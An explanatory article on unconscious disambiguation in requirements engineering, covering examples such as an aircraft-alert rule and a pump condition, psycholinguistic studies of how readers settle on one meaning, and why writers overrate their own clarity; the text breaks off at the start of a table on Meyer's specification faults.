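# Unconscious disambiguation: why writers and reviewers miss ambiguity in requirements

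## What unconscious disambiguation is

Unconscious disambiguation happens when someone reads a sentence that has more than one meaning, takes one and never notices the others. The term comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering in which people work out what a system should do and write it down as requirements. Each requirement states something the system must do or be, usually in one or a few sentences of ordinary language. Programmers build from requirements and testers check the result against them, so a meaning that a reader picked without knowing it can end up in the finished system.

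Alan Davis gave an example in a 1993 textbook on software requirements. A system has to raise an alert for aircraft which are "non-friendly and have an unknown mission or the potential to enter restricted airspace" in the next five minutes. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity in software requirements and legal contracts, trace the trouble to the words "and" and "or", since English has no fixed rule for which of them to apply first. Let N stand for "non-friendly", U for "has an unknown mission" and P for "could enter restricted airspace within five minutes". A reader can group the three conditions in two ways:

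- the narrow reading, N and (U or P)
- the wide reading, (N and U) or P

Three yes-or-no conditions make eight kinds of aircraft. For the four non-friendly kinds, both readings give an alert exactly when U or P holds. A friendly aircraft never causes an alert under the narrow reading, because N fails, but under the wide reading it causes one whenever P holds, whatever its mission. The readings therefore differ only for the two kinds of friendly aircraft that are about to enter the airspace. A tester who tries only non-friendly aircraft will see the same behaviour from a program built on either reading.

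The narrow reading is the more natural English, because the verb "have" governs both the mission and the potential. But a programmer who types the three conditions in the order of the sentence, without brackets, gets the wide reading, because "and" binds more tightly than "or" in Boolean algebra and most programming languages. Berry and colleagues warn that nobody can assume this convention for ordinary prose, but someone who does may still find the sentence clear.

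### Readings, readers and writers

A reading is one definite meaning that a person takes from a sentence. A sentence can leave a detail open without having a second reading. Berry and colleagues, following the linguist D. A. Cruse, compare two remarks. A person who hears that Sue is visiting her cousin need not decide whether the cousin is a man or a woman, since the word covers both. A person who hears "We finally reached the bank" has to decide between a riverbank and a financial bank, and has to choose the one the speaker meant. The aircraft sentence is like the remark about the bank, because a programmer cannot write an alert that leaves the grouping open.

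Disambiguating a sentence means settling on one of its readings. People can do this consciously. For example, an engineer may see both groupings of the aircraft sentence, think the narrow one is more likely, and ask the customer about it. In unconscious disambiguation, the engineer sees only one grouping and doesn't realize there is anything to ask. Some authors write "subconscious" or "unrecognized" instead of "unconscious" and mean the same thing.

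Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, describes a flip side to this for writers. In unconscious ambiguation, or unconscious ambiguity, the writer produces a sentence with a second reading and does not notice it. Davis's example could easily arise that way, from an author who had the narrow grouping firmly in mind. The handbook leaves aside deliberate ambiguity, such as the careful wording of a peace agreement between enemies.

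### The document and its reviewers

A requirements document, or software requirements specification, states what one system must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. Software professionals usually write it for a client from another field. They interview the client's people, watch them work and negotiate with them. The client's representatives then check that the text captures what they meant. Designers, programmers and testers work from the document, and it often forms part of the contract.

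In a University of Trento survey of businesses, cited by Berry and colleagues, 71.8% of the documents available for requirements analysis were in common natural language, 15.9% in structured natural language and only 5.3% in a formalized language. Berry and colleagues also point out that the engineers who wrote a specification commonly move on to other projects, leaving the people who build from it with nobody to question. But access to the author doesn't prevent unconscious disambiguation, because a programmer who sees only one reading has no question to ask.

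Before building starts, a team normally checks the document for defects in a review or, more formally, an inspection. To catch ambiguity, reviewers need to find the second reading that the writer missed, while it can still be fixed by changing a few words. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, found that some inspection techniques offer little more for this than a checklist item asking whether the requirement is ambiguous. They thought the item was not much help, because the major problem with ambiguity is that people are not aware of it. Reviewers who see only the narrow grouping of the aircraft sentence will answer "no" in good faith, and the sentence will pass. An ambiguity that stays in a document after review and discussion because nobody noticed it is called a persistent ambiguity.

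### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back to *Exploring Requirements* (1989), a book by Don Gause and Gerald Weinberg. They set the problem "create a means for protecting a small group of human beings" from a hostile environment, then show three solutions: an igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station. Much of the variation comes from what the problem statement leaves out, such as cost, materials and the kind of hostility, and some comes from its wording. For example, "small" could describe 25,000 people if the group were the crowd at a university football game.

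Gause and Weinberg then notice that they have been writing about "structures" for several paragraphs, although the problem statement never uses that word and asks only for a "means". The slip, which may have been staged for the lesson, ruled out solutions that were open at the start, such as protecting the group from winter by moving south. They add that designers and clients clear up the obvious ambiguities in casual conversation, while subtler ones "may be resolved unconsciously in the designer's mind". Here they describe unconscious disambiguation, though they do not yet name it.

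*Measuring Requirements Ambiguity* (2014), a later chapter of the same work that Weinberg posted on his blog Secrets of Consulting, treats ambiguity as diversity of interpretation, so a requirement is ambiguous to the extent that people working on it independently arrive at different results. On this view, one person cannot determine how ambiguous a sentence is, however carefully they study it.

Gause returned to the subject in a tutorial at a requirements engineering conference in June 2000. Berry cites that tutorial for the phenomenon and the 1989 book for its original formulation. According to Berry and colleagues, Gause listed the five most important sources of requirements failure as poorly managed conflict, no clear statement of the design problem, too much unrecognized disambiguation, not knowing who is responsible for what, and too little awareness of requirements risk. He reasoned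 that people who disambiguate unconsciously go on to make unconscious design decisions, or make conscious decisions based on assumptions they never examined.

Berry and colleagues find it instructive that unrecognized disambiguation is listed beside causes of failure that everybody accepts. The list is a practitioner's judgement, based on long experience of projects. It is worth taking seriously, but it is not a count of failed projects by cause, and it doesn't estimate how much failure each cause accounts for. Such a count would be hard to make, because when a programmer misreads a requirement without knowing it, the project's records are likely to show a coding error or a customer who changed his mind. The causes also overlap, since an unclear problem statement invites readers to settle its meaning for themselves.

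Between 2001 and 2007, Berry and his co-authors shifted the idea's focus from broad design problems to single words. Berry gives the example "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." One reader takes this to mean that the filter marks such mail but does not delete it, another that it marks no other mail, and a third could combine the two. All three are reasonable things to want from a spam filter, so general knowledge does not rule any out, and a programmer who has one in mind can write the code without pausing.

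On his research page at the University of Waterloo, Berry makes the broadest form of the claim, that "very often" every reader of a document subconsciously settles on the first interpretation they find and thinks it is the only one. The page gives no figure for how often this happens. Kamsties and colleagues pointed out that when several people do this with the same sentence, the stakeholders come away with different understandings without knowing it. The developers then build something the users did not intend, believing that they followed the requirements.

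### Four cases

Unconscious disambiguation is done by a single reader and need not cause trouble. Whether it does depends on how that reader's interpretation compares with other people's. The possible cases differ in whether anyone noticed the ambiguity and whether everyone took the same reading. The terms for these cases come largely from Chantree's doctoral thesis, *Identifying nocuous ambiguity in natural language requirements* (2007), on software that picks out the ambiguities likely to cause misunderstanding.

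| | Everyone takes the same reading | People take different readings |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone notices** | Acknowledged ambiguity: the wording is loose, but nobody is misled | Acknowledged ambiguity: an open question that people can put to the writer |
| **Nobody notices** | Harmless, provided that the shared reading is the intended one | Unacknowledged ambiguity: each person thinks the sentence clear |

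An acknowledged ambiguity is one that a reader notices and can report. Suppose a programmer and a customer both see the two groupings in the aircraft sentence. If they agree that the narrow one is meant, someone adds a pair of commas or rewrites the line. If they disagree, they argue until they know what to build. They may also decide to leave the wording alone for now. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen, whom Berry and colleagues quote, thought that ambiguity in early requirements can be useful because it keeps people from settling trade-offs too soon.

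Unconscious disambiguation is an ordinary part of reading when nobody notices the ambiguity and everyone settles on the same meaning. Berry gives the example "All persons have a unique national insurance number." Grammatically, this could mean that the whole population shares one number, but that reading is so absurd that most readers never think of it, and developers build the software as if the sentence had only one meaning. Chantree calls such ambiguities innocuous and argues that people should leave them alone.

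The remaining case is unacknowledged ambiguity, in which readers interpret a sentence differently while each thinks it is clear. Suppose the customer holds the wide reading of the aircraft sentence and the programmer the narrow one. The customer approves the document because it expresses what he wants. The programmer builds from it without asking questions because nothing in it seems odd. If a cautious manager brings them together and asks whether the requirement is clear, both say yes, and everyone leaves more confident than before. Neither the document nor either person's behavior reveals the difference until a friendly aircraft heads for the restricted airspace and no alert sounds. This is the only one of the four cases that is both invisible and harmful. When people notice that they differ, they can ask, and when they agree on the intended meaning without noticing the other, no harm results.

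The borders between the cases are less firm than they look in a table. Chantree stresses that an ambiguity is acknowledged or unacknowledged only for a fixed group of readers. A team may discuss the aircraft sentence, settle on the narrow reading and leave the text unchanged, and then a new programmer joins and adopts the wide one. A reader who notices an ambiguity may also assume that the writer intended it, and feel free to choose a reading.

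Agreement is also a matter of degree. Davis proposed giving a sentence to ten people and calling it probably ambiguous if they interpret it in more than one way. Berry and colleagues reply that even if all ten agree, an eleventh person might read it differently. For the same reason, they doubt that any specification meets the standard of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which says every requirement must have only one interpretation. Chantree handles this with an adjustable threshold for how much disagreement counts as dangerous. A team working on a safety-critical system would set it to tolerate very little.

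Who is in the group also matters. David Parnas and two colleagues described a requirement to shut off pumps when the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". This could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over the four seconds. The software engineers all silently assumed the minimum. But the tank had waves in it, and if each trough dips below 100 meters, the pumps keep running while the water is dangerously high. Berry and colleagues admit that they too saw no ambiguity at first and assumed the minimum, because they had not heard about the waves.

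If the group is only the software engineers, the pump requirement is like the national insurance number, an ambiguity that nobody noticed and everybody read the same way. Chantree expects a shared reading to generally be the one the writer intended, but here it was wrong for the tank. To find out whether everyone took the same reading, we therefore have to ask people who know what the requirement is for, not just the builders. The pump requirement is not unusual. Kamsties and colleagues report that one requirements document contained 4 purely linguistic ambiguities, which anyone with an ear for language can spot, and 54 that only a reader who knew the particular system and its setting could see.

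## How a reader settles on one meaning without noticing the others

Text is ambiguous much more often than readers notice. Wasow, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, points out that any good dictionary gives several definitions for most words, and that the words people use most often tend to be the most ambiguous. Yet people read quickly, and nearly every sentence seems to mean one thing. Since the 1960s psychologists have studied how readers settle on one meaning by giving short sentences to volunteers, usually students, and timing how fast they read, answer questions or react to words on a screen.

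These experiments deal with two main kinds of ambiguity. In a lexical ambiguity, one word has two meanings, like "bank". In a structural ambiguity, the words keep their meanings but fit together in more than one way. For example, "The technician shall restart the pump with the remote control" could mean that the technician uses a remote control to restart the pump, or that the technician restarts whichever of several pumps has a remote control. In linguistic terms, "with the remote control" can attach to the verb "restart" or to the noun "pump". The aircraft sentence is also structurally ambiguous because its "and" and "or" can be grouped in two ways.

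To understand an ambiguous sentence, a reader has to find a meaning for each word, work out how the words fit together, and combine the result with what the context makes likely. These steps overlap, and the reader can lose a second possible meaning at any of them.

### Both meanings of a word, briefly

In 1979 the psychologist David Swinney played recorded sentences to people watching a screen. One sentence was about a man who found spiders, roaches and other bugs in the corner of his room. While it played, a string of letters appeared, and the listener had to decide whether it was a word. People recognize a word faster just after meeting one with a related meaning, which psychologists call priming, so their reaction times show which meanings of "bugs" are active. Immediately after "bugs", listeners were faster at recognizing both "ant" and "spy", although the sentence was clearly about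 insects, not hidden microphones. Three syllables later, they were faster only for "ant".

Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, used the same method to compare common and rare meanings. Some sentences favored a word's common meaning, which it has at least 75% of the time, and others favored a rare meaning, which it has less than 25% of the time. According to the teaching page *Cross modal lexical decision*, both meanings were active right after the word, but 1.5 seconds later only the one that fitted the sentence was. Context therefore determined which meaning stayed active, even when it favored the rare one.

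*Automatic Access of the Meanings of Ambiguous Words in Context* (Seidenberg et al., 1982) found that listeners selected one meaning of an ambiguous word within about 200 milliseconds. For words with two noun meanings, though, only the matching meaning ever became active if the sentence already contained a closely related word. Psychologists have since disagreed about how much context affects which meanings become active at first, but on either view, a meaning that doesn't fit is inactive within a second or so.

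This process works well when the reader has the right context, but a reader with the wrong context loses the intended meaning just as quickly. Recent experience also affects which meaning comes to mind. Rodd and colleagues found in 2013 and 2016 that people who had recently heard one meaning of an ambiguous word were more likely to think of that meaning later, and a follow-up study found that the effect carries over between listening and reading. Two engineers from different projects may therefore lean toward different meanings of the same word before they start reading the same specification.

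### What happens when the other meaning turns up

In *The comprehension and verification of ambiguous sentences* (1968), Foss, Bever and Silver described three ways a listener might handle an ambiguous sentence. The listener could work out every interpretation and then choose one, wait for more information before interpreting the sentence, or work out one interpretation immediately and keep it unless something went wrong.

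To find out which of these things people do, researchers played sentences to 40 students and showed a picture at the end of each one. The students had to say as quickly as possible whether the picture matched the sentence. For 12 of the 72 sentences, half the students heard an ambiguous version and the other half heard an unambiguous version with the same pictures. For example, "The boy is looking up the street" came with a picture of a boy and either a road or a map. An earlier test with 20 other students had established which meaning people thought of first.

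When the picture showed the expected meaning, students responded as fast as they did to an unambiguous sentence, but they wrongly rejected 10.8% of the pictures, compared with an error rate of 1.3% for unambiguous sentences. When it showed the unexpected meaning, they rejected 27.5% and took about 1.3 seconds instead of 1.2 to accept the rest. The delay was larger when the experimenters sorted the pictures by the meaning each student reported expecting instead of by the earlier test. These results are what we would expect if a listener works out one meaning and has to go back for the other.

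The experiment was small, and most of the delay came from the lexical ambiguities. The delay for structural ambiguities was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Still, more than a quarter of the time, students called a picture wrong although it correctly showed the sentence, much as a tester might reject a program that correctly implements a reading the tester never thought of. Most of the time they did recover the second meaning, and it took them only about a tenth of a second longer. The second meaning is easy to find once something points to it, but a requirements document has no picture to show readers the meaning they missed.

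For one of the twelve sentences, 18 of the 20 students who heard it said they had expected the meaning that the earlier test had classed as unexpected, apparently because the speaker's intonation had changed slightly between recordings. Written requirements have no intonation, so each reader supplies their own.

### Looking for a second meaning

MacKay and Bever (1967) told people that every sentence they were about to read was ambiguous and had them say "yes" when they found the second meaning. People were fastest with lexical ambiguities. They were slower with what linguists then called surface structure ambiguities, in which the words can be grouped in two ways, as in "The stout doctor's wife stayed at home." They were slowest with deep structure ambiguities, in which the same words play different grammatical roles, as in "The mayor ordered the police to stop drinking", which could mean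 that the police must stop drinking themselves or that they must stop other people from drinking. Foss and colleagues add that people in this experiment could easily say which meaning they had seen first.

Prideaux and Baker (1976), in *The Recognition of Ambiguity*, doubted the difference between the two structural kinds because eight of MacKay and Bever's ten deep structure sentences had two clauses, while nearly all the others had one. People may have been slow because those sentences were complicated. In Prideaux and Baker's own experiment, every sentence had 12 words and two clauses. Thirty students without training in linguistics saw examples of each kind of ambiguity, then read 32 sentences, 24 of them ambiguous, for seven seconds each and marked whether each one was ambiguous. The students missed fewer lexical ambiguities than structural ones, but the number they missed did not differ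 significantly between the two structural kinds.

For our purposes, the more important result is that the students missed about 43% of the ambiguities, based on the errors in Prideaux and Baker's table. They missed about 35% of the lexical ones and 47% of the structural ones, even though they knew they were looking for ambiguity, had just seen examples, and had plenty of time to read 12 words. The real rate may have been higher, since a student who marked "yes" could have been guessing. Prideaux and Baker asked the students afterwards to write out both meanings of the sentences they had marked, and most found this hard.

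People often miss a second meaning even when they look for one. A reviewer who is also checking whether a requirement is correct, complete and testable has less attention for that search.

### Whether readers choose at all

Several models of reading from the 1990s assumed that a reader's candidate interpretations compete, so that an ambiguous sentence should take longer to read than a clear one. In 1998 Traxler, Pickering and Clifton, in *Adjunct attachment is not a form of lexical ambiguity resolution*, tracked people's eye movements over sentences like these:

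- The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated.
- The son of the princess who scratched himself in public was terribly humiliated.
- The son of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated.

In the first sentence, either the maid or the princess may have done the scratching. In the other two, "himself" or "herself" shows who did. People read the ambiguous sentence fastest. Van Gompel and colleagues found the same in 2001 with "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with the rifle", which has the same structure as the pump requirement. People read it faster than a version with "leopard" in place of "poacher", since a leopard couldn't have been carrying the rifle.

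Van Gompel and colleagues explained this as a race. The reader builds the possible structures at the same time, and whichever one finishes first becomes the interpretation. In the sentences about the son, some readers will have picked the wrong person before they reach "himself" or "herself" and have to revise, which raises the average reading time. In the sentence about the maid, "herself" fits whoever they picked, so nobody has to revise. This is called a selection account because the reader commits to one reading and drops the other. It closely fits the idea of unconscious disambiguation, since when either reading fits, the reader finds nothing later in the sentence to show that a choice was made.

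Another explanation is that the reader never decided who was scratching. *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro, 2002) argued that people often build an interpretation that is incomplete or even wrong, but good enough for what they are doing. In one experiment behind this view, readers of "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" correctly answered that the baby played in the crib, but many also said that Anna dressed the baby, which the grammar rules out. In another, listeners made mistakes about who bit whom in "The dog was bitten by the man", presumably because dogs usually do the biting. Ferreira and Patson (2007) compared this way of understanding to the rules of thumb that people use to make quick decisions. These experiments show that people misunderstand clear sentences, but whether readers leave ambiguous ones undecided needed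 a separate test.

Swets, Desmet, Clifton and colleagues (2008), in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, noticed that earlier experimenters had never asked readers who did the scratching. In the 2008 experiment, 144 students read sentences like those about the maid and the son one word at a time by pressing a button. A third of the students got a question about the scratching after every such sentence, such as "Did the maid scratch in public?" Another third got an easy question every time, such as "Was anyone humiliated?", and the rest got an easy question only occasionally.

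The students who got easy questions read the ambiguous sentences faster than the clear ones, as in the earlier experiments. The students who expected questions about the scratching read more slowly, spending 586 milliseconds on the word "himself" or "herself", against 449 and 472 in the other groups. They read the ambiguous sentences about as fast as those in which the princess did the scratching, and were slower only on those in which the son did. Swets and colleagues took this to mean that readers who expect questions about their interpretation do settle on one, and tend to choose the nearer noun.

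Students also took longer to answer a question about the scratching after an ambiguous sentence than after a clear one, but ambiguity did not affect how long they took to answer the easy questions. If they had already chosen between the maid and the princess, ambiguity should not have slowed their answers about the scratching either. Swets and colleagues concluded that readers had often left the meaning open and worked out an answer only when asked.

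Supporters of the race model reply that someone who answers one question after another about the same kind of sentence may start looking for the other meaning, even after choosing one, and that this would also slow the answers. Swets and colleagues call this explanation reasonable but say that nothing else supports it. Van Gompel and colleagues also argued that a reader can't know that a leopard with a rifle is absurd without interpreting the phrase, so the reader must interpret every such phrase. Swets and colleagues answer that a reader might look closely enough to reject an absurd interpretation without choosing between two sensible ones.

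Later work has not settled the matter. Tan and Foltz (2020) found the same advantage for ambiguous sentences among Chinese learners of English. Von der Malsburg and Vasishth (2013) tracked Spanish readers' eye movements and found signs that those with less working memory commit to one meaning less often. However, Logacev argued in a doctoral thesis that the evidence from Swets and colleagues is inconclusive, and reported an experiment on Turkish relative clauses that counts against the idea that readers leave ambiguities open to save effort.

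How a reader settles on one meaning may depend on the kind of ambiguity. The word "bank" has two unrelated meanings, and it's hard to picture the scene without choosing one. A phrase such as "who scratched herself in public" adds a detail to a scene that already makes sense, so the reader can leave open whom it describes. Frazier and Clifton proposed in 1996 that readers immediately work out how the core of a sentence fits together, such as the verb and its object, but connect extra phrases only loosely until something forces a decision.

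Dwivedi (2013) tested a third type with "Every boy climbed a tree", which could mean one tree or many. When readers had no questions to answer, they read the next sentence equally fast whether it began "The tree" or "The trees", which suggests they hadn't decided how many trees there were. When they had to answer questions about the number of trees, they read the singular version more slowly. The requirement that all persons have a unique national insurance number has the same form. Most readers probably never think of the absurd reading, that everyone shares one number, but they may not have fully worked out the sensible one either.

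### What each view predicts about a requirement

Suppose a reviewer has read the pump requirement and someone then asks, "Does the pump need to have a remote control?"

On the selection account, the reviewer already has an answer. If she understood that the technician uses a remote control, she will quickly and confidently say no. If a colleague understood that only one of the pumps has a remote control, he will say yes just as confidently. Both can truthfully report that they understood the sentence that way when they read it. If someone shows them the other reading, they may reject it at first, like the students who called the picture wrong, and then see it.

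If readers leave such phrases open, the reviewer may have understood only that a technician restarts a pump and that a remote control is involved. The question makes her work out the rest, so she answers more slowly, but she may still believe she is reporting what she understood all along. She might have answered differently on another day, after seeing a different pump. But she won't necessarily agree with whatever the question suggests. In the experiment by Swets and colleagues, about 58% of the answers favored the princess whether the question named the princess or the maid.

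The two views also differ on when the harm is done. If the programmer selects a meaning as he reads, he chooses before he starts to write the program. If he leaves the phrase open, he chooses when he has to write a particular line of code, and may do so for convenience. Strictly speaking, only the first is unconscious disambiguation by a reader, but he can also make the second choice without noticing, and the customer gets the same program.

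On either view, asking the reviewer whether the requirement is clear tells us very little, because she has either one meaning or a vague one in mind, and neither feels like a problem. She can't rely on difficulty in reading as a warning either, since people often read ambiguous sentences faster than clear ones. On both views, a question that needs a definite answer will reveal a difference between two reviewers, which is why some review methods ask readers such questions. But expecting hard questions may only make a single reviewer choose one reading more firmly. Swets and colleagues measured how their students read and answered, but did not ask whether they had noticed two meanings.

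### From student volunteers to engineers

None of these experiments tested professional engineers reading specifications. The volunteers were mostly students, who read or heard isolated sentences about maids, hunters and boys, and most of the differences in time were fractions of a second. An engineer can reread a requirement, come back to it the next day and look up the section it refers to, and so has many chances to notice a meaning missed at first.

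A reader's purpose probably matters as much for engineers as for students. Swets and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment in which Mistler-Lachman gave people ambiguous sentences and three tasks. Ambiguity slowed people down when they had to judge whether a sentence fitted its context or write a sentence to follow it, but not when they only had to judge whether it made sense. Swets and colleagues also cite work on inference. After reading a text that depended on an unstated fact, such as that water puts out fire, people were faster to confirm that fact, but not if they had read the text only to find spelling mistakes. Reviewing a specification for typing errors and general sense is probably close to these shallow tasks, while writing code from it is closer to writing the next sentence.

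The position of a word in the sentence may matter too. Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004), in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, showed people a short text twice and asked them to spot the word that had changed. How much detail of a word's meaning they took in depended on whether the sentence emphasized it. Requirements often put a condition or an exception at the edge of the sentence, where the same effect would make a second meaning easier to miss.

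Expertise probably both helps and hinders readers of requirements. An engineer who knows the system can rule out readings that a student could not, and many of these will be wrong. But the same knowledge provides strong context, which quickly removes the second meaning of a word. Team members who share a background will tend to miss the same readings, leaving nobody to point them out.

The experiments also cover only ambiguities that come from words and grammar, where any speaker of the language has both readings available. Most of the ambiguities that Kamsties and colleagues counted were ones that only someone who knows the system can see. The software engineers who hadn't heard about the waves in the tank had no reason to think of a mean level, so they had no second reading to suppress, and reading the sentence more slowly would not have helped.

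## Why writers think their own sentences are clear

A reader has to work out a requirement's meaning from its words, whereas the writer starts with a meaning and looks for words to express it. When the writer rereads the sentence, the intended meaning comes to mind first and acts as a strong context, which quickly shuts out any other meaning.

Rereading is therefore a weak test, because it shows the writer only whether the sentence can express what he meant. A writer who meant either grouping in the aircraft sentence will find that the sentence can express it. Any ambiguous sentence passes if the intended meaning is one of its readings. The writer needs to know whether somebody who doesn't already have the meaning would arrive at it, and he can't find that out alone because he can't put the meaning out of his mind. Leaving the draft for a few days may help with a single phrase, but he will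 still know what the system is for.

In an unpublished 1990 study, Elizabeth Newton had people choose one of 25 familiar songs and tap its rhythm for a listener. The listeners rarely identified the song, and did so far less often than the tappers predicted. Presumably the tappers heard the tune in their heads while the listeners heard only the knocking. Writers who reread their own requirements are in much the same position as the tappers, because they already know what they meant.

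### What speakers think their listeners understood

*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002) measured this kind of overconfidence. Each speaker was given an ambiguous sentence, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", in which either person could be riding, and one meaning to convey. The speaker said the sentence to a listener and then estimated whether the listener had understood that meaning. Most speakers overestimated how often they had been understood.

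Keysar told the University of Chicago Chronicle that the speakers had been warned about the ambiguity and still thought their intonation would make the meaning clear. They overestimated how clear they were more often when the structure of the sentence was ambiguous than when a single word was. Henly's explanation was that speakers could see that tone of voice can't tell a listener which sense of a word they mean.

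The aircraft requirement is structurally ambiguous, the kind of ambiguity that speakers misjudged most. But written requirements have no intonation, and a writer who keeps this in mind might judge structural ambiguity as realistically as the speakers judged ambiguous words. Or he might hear the right pauses in his head as he rereads and forget that other readers won't. We can't tell which from the experiment, because everyone in it was speaking aloud.

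Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers who knew what the speaker intended. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the listener understood, so knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain why speakers do. Keysar thought that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who feel that a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they pick the numbers themselves. If the same is true of writing, a colleague who has been told what a requirement is supposed to mean may judge its clarity better than the person who wrote it.

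Unlike most writers, the speakers knew that a second meaning existed. The experiment therefore shows that noticing an ambiguity isn't always enough, but it doesn't show how often people write ambiguous sentences without noticing. An engineer may see the second grouping in the aircraft sentence and leave the wording alone because he is sure that everybody will know what he means.

Keysar and other researchers found a similar gap among hospital interns handing over patients to a colleague. For 60% of the patients, the information that the departing intern considered most important was not what the incoming intern picked out as most important. The interns still thought the quality of the handoff was high. The problem was more a difference in emphasis than different interpretations of the same words, but the interns were trained and had a strong reason to make themselves understood.

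Savitsky and colleagues found in 2011 that people overestimate how well they communicate even more when they talk to close friends, whom they expect to know what they mean. An engineer writing for a longtime team may make the same mistake. Listeners are overconfident too. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), native Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more in Spanish than in Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and native Mandarin speakers showed the opposite pattern. People were more confident in the language closer to their own, which led them to overestimate more. A colleague who assures the writer that a requirement in plain English makes sense may have the same kind of confidence.

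### Which ambiguities speakers avoid

Overconfidence would do less harm if people avoided ambiguous wording. In *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?*, Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005) tested whether they do. (This is Victor Ferreira, not the Ferreira who studied good-enough reading.) In some trials, speakers had to describe an object such as a bat, the flying mammal, when a baseball bat was also among the objects. A listener who heard only "the bat" couldn't tell which one they meant.

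Speakers avoided the ambiguous word only some of the time. It made no difference whether they were about to describe the baseball bat too. But once they had called the animal a bat, they consistently avoided using the same word for the baseball bat. Ferreira and his colleagues concluded that people can sometimes detect an ambiguity before they speak.

Having to use the same expression for a second meaning reliably stopped the speakers. Someone writing a requirement seldom has to do this. A writer who has the narrow grouping in mind for the aircraft sentence never needs the same words for the wide one, so nothing draws his attention to the ambiguity. He is more likely to notice that a term such as "account" is ambiguous if the document uses it first for a customer's login and later for a bank account.

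The evidence is less encouraging for whole sentences. Ferreira (2008), in *Ambiguity, Accessibility, and a Division of Labor for Communicative Success*, reviewed evidence that speakers rarely avoid ambiguous sentences and seem to choose whatever is easiest to say. Ferreira (2006), in *Avoid Ambiguity! (If You Can)*, had called the evidence mixed. One of his examples was "The team defeated in the Super Bowl vowed revenge". A reader may think at first that the team defeated somebody, which the writer could prevent by adding "that was" before "defeated". Unlike the aircraft sentence, sentences like this become clear before they end. Writers have more time than speakers to look for ambiguity, so these results may understate what a careful writer can do.

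### Guessing how many others agree

A writer who decides that a sentence is clear is also predicting how other people will read it. Research on contracts suggests that such predictions are too optimistic. False consensus bias is the tendency to believe that most people share one's view when they don't. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) reports experiments on this bias with laypeople and judges. The laypeople read scenarios about insurance contracts, of a kind that courts had decided inconsistently. People tended to overestimate how many others would agree with their interpretation.

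Suppose an insurance policy excludes damage from "earth movement", and a burst pipe washes away the soil under a house. Of ten readers, six think the policy covers the damage and four think it doesn't. If every reader expects eight of the ten to agree with them, the majority's guess is too high by two people and the minority's by four. People in the minority can't detect their larger error from the wording or from their own experience of reading it. A writer in the majority who checks with one colleague has a 60% chance of hearing his own reading, and may then stop checking.

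A large replication by researchers at Stanford University, *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, gave results consistent with those of Solan and colleagues. But the amount of agreement and the strength of the bias varied widely between items, and the researchers could not explain most of this variation. A writer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from his estimate.

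Teaching people about the false consensus effect may not help much either. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, neither education nor large rewards for accuracy seem to eliminate it. The society's examples are beliefs about the world. In one sample, the 30% of students who believed that there is alien life with technology thought that about 60% of their peers agreed. People may be less attached to their reading of a sentence than to opinions like these, and readier to change it once they see another.

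Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010) pointed out in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* that the question "Is this text ambiguous?" has two meanings. Someone who calls a statute ambiguous may be unsure what it means, or may be claiming that ordinary readers would disagree about it. Farnsworth and his colleagues developed a survey to study how people make such judgements, and concluded that the difference matters a great deal in practice.

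The distinction also matters for requirements. A programmer who sees only one reading of a sentence will say it isn't ambiguous if he takes the question to be about his own reading. If he takes it to be about other readers, he has to guess what they think, and false consensus will push him toward guessing that they agree with him. He could avoid guessing by giving the sentence to several people, as Davis proposed.

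Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, proposed that courts do something similar. Instead of a judge deciding what a disputed contract term means, the court would survey a large, representative group of people and adopt the majority's reading. The same method can show which change of wording would have made the intended meaning clearer, which would help a writer most. A majority vote is less useful for a requirement because most readers may have missed something about the system, as in the pump case, where all the software engineers would have voted for the minimum water level.

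In *Ambiguity in Law*, the legal writer Bryan Garner argues that disagreement alone doesn't make a text ambiguous. The usual legal test is whether the text allows more than one reasonable interpretation. Courts have good reason to insist on this, since the parties to a lawsuit profit from finding a second meaning. But when a customer and a programmer honestly understand a requirement differently, it's worth rewriting even if one of them read it carelessly, because the customer will get the wrong program either way.

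### One small problem, written three times

Even experts who know that specifications are hard to write can leave a second reading in one. In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a paper on constructing programs and proving them correct. His example was a program that splits a text made of words into lines. The program may break a line only where the text already has a blank or a new line, must fill each line "as far as possible", and may not put more than a set number of characters, MAXPOS, on any line.

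Naur wrote these conditions himself, along with the program and a proof that it met them. But a proof can only compare a program with the conditions as the proof's author understands them. Somebody who writes both a task for an AI model and the tests that grade its work has the same problem. In the 1970s, the testing experts John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found seven errors in Naur's program, some minor and some serious. Their work, which began with *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), was partly a reply to people who thought that proofs made testing unnecessary.

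They traced part of the trouble to Naur's statement of the problem, which, for example, did not provide for a word longer than a line. If MAXPOS is 10 and the text contains "incomprehensible", which has 16 letters, no output can meet his conditions, because the program may neither split the word nor print a line that long. Here the statement omits a case rather than allowing two readings, but the cause may be similar, since an author who pictures ordinary words has no reason to think of one longer than a line.

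Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a new specification, four times as long as Naur's, and remarked on how difficult it was to make it precise. Meyer (1985), in *On Formalism in Specifications*, then examined their version. Meyer thought it had been prepared with exceptional care, and still found six of what he called the seven sins of the specifier in it. Colyer (2016), in *On formalism in specifications*, a blog post about the paper, gives examples, including these:

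| Fault | Meyer's definition, in brief | Example from the new specification |
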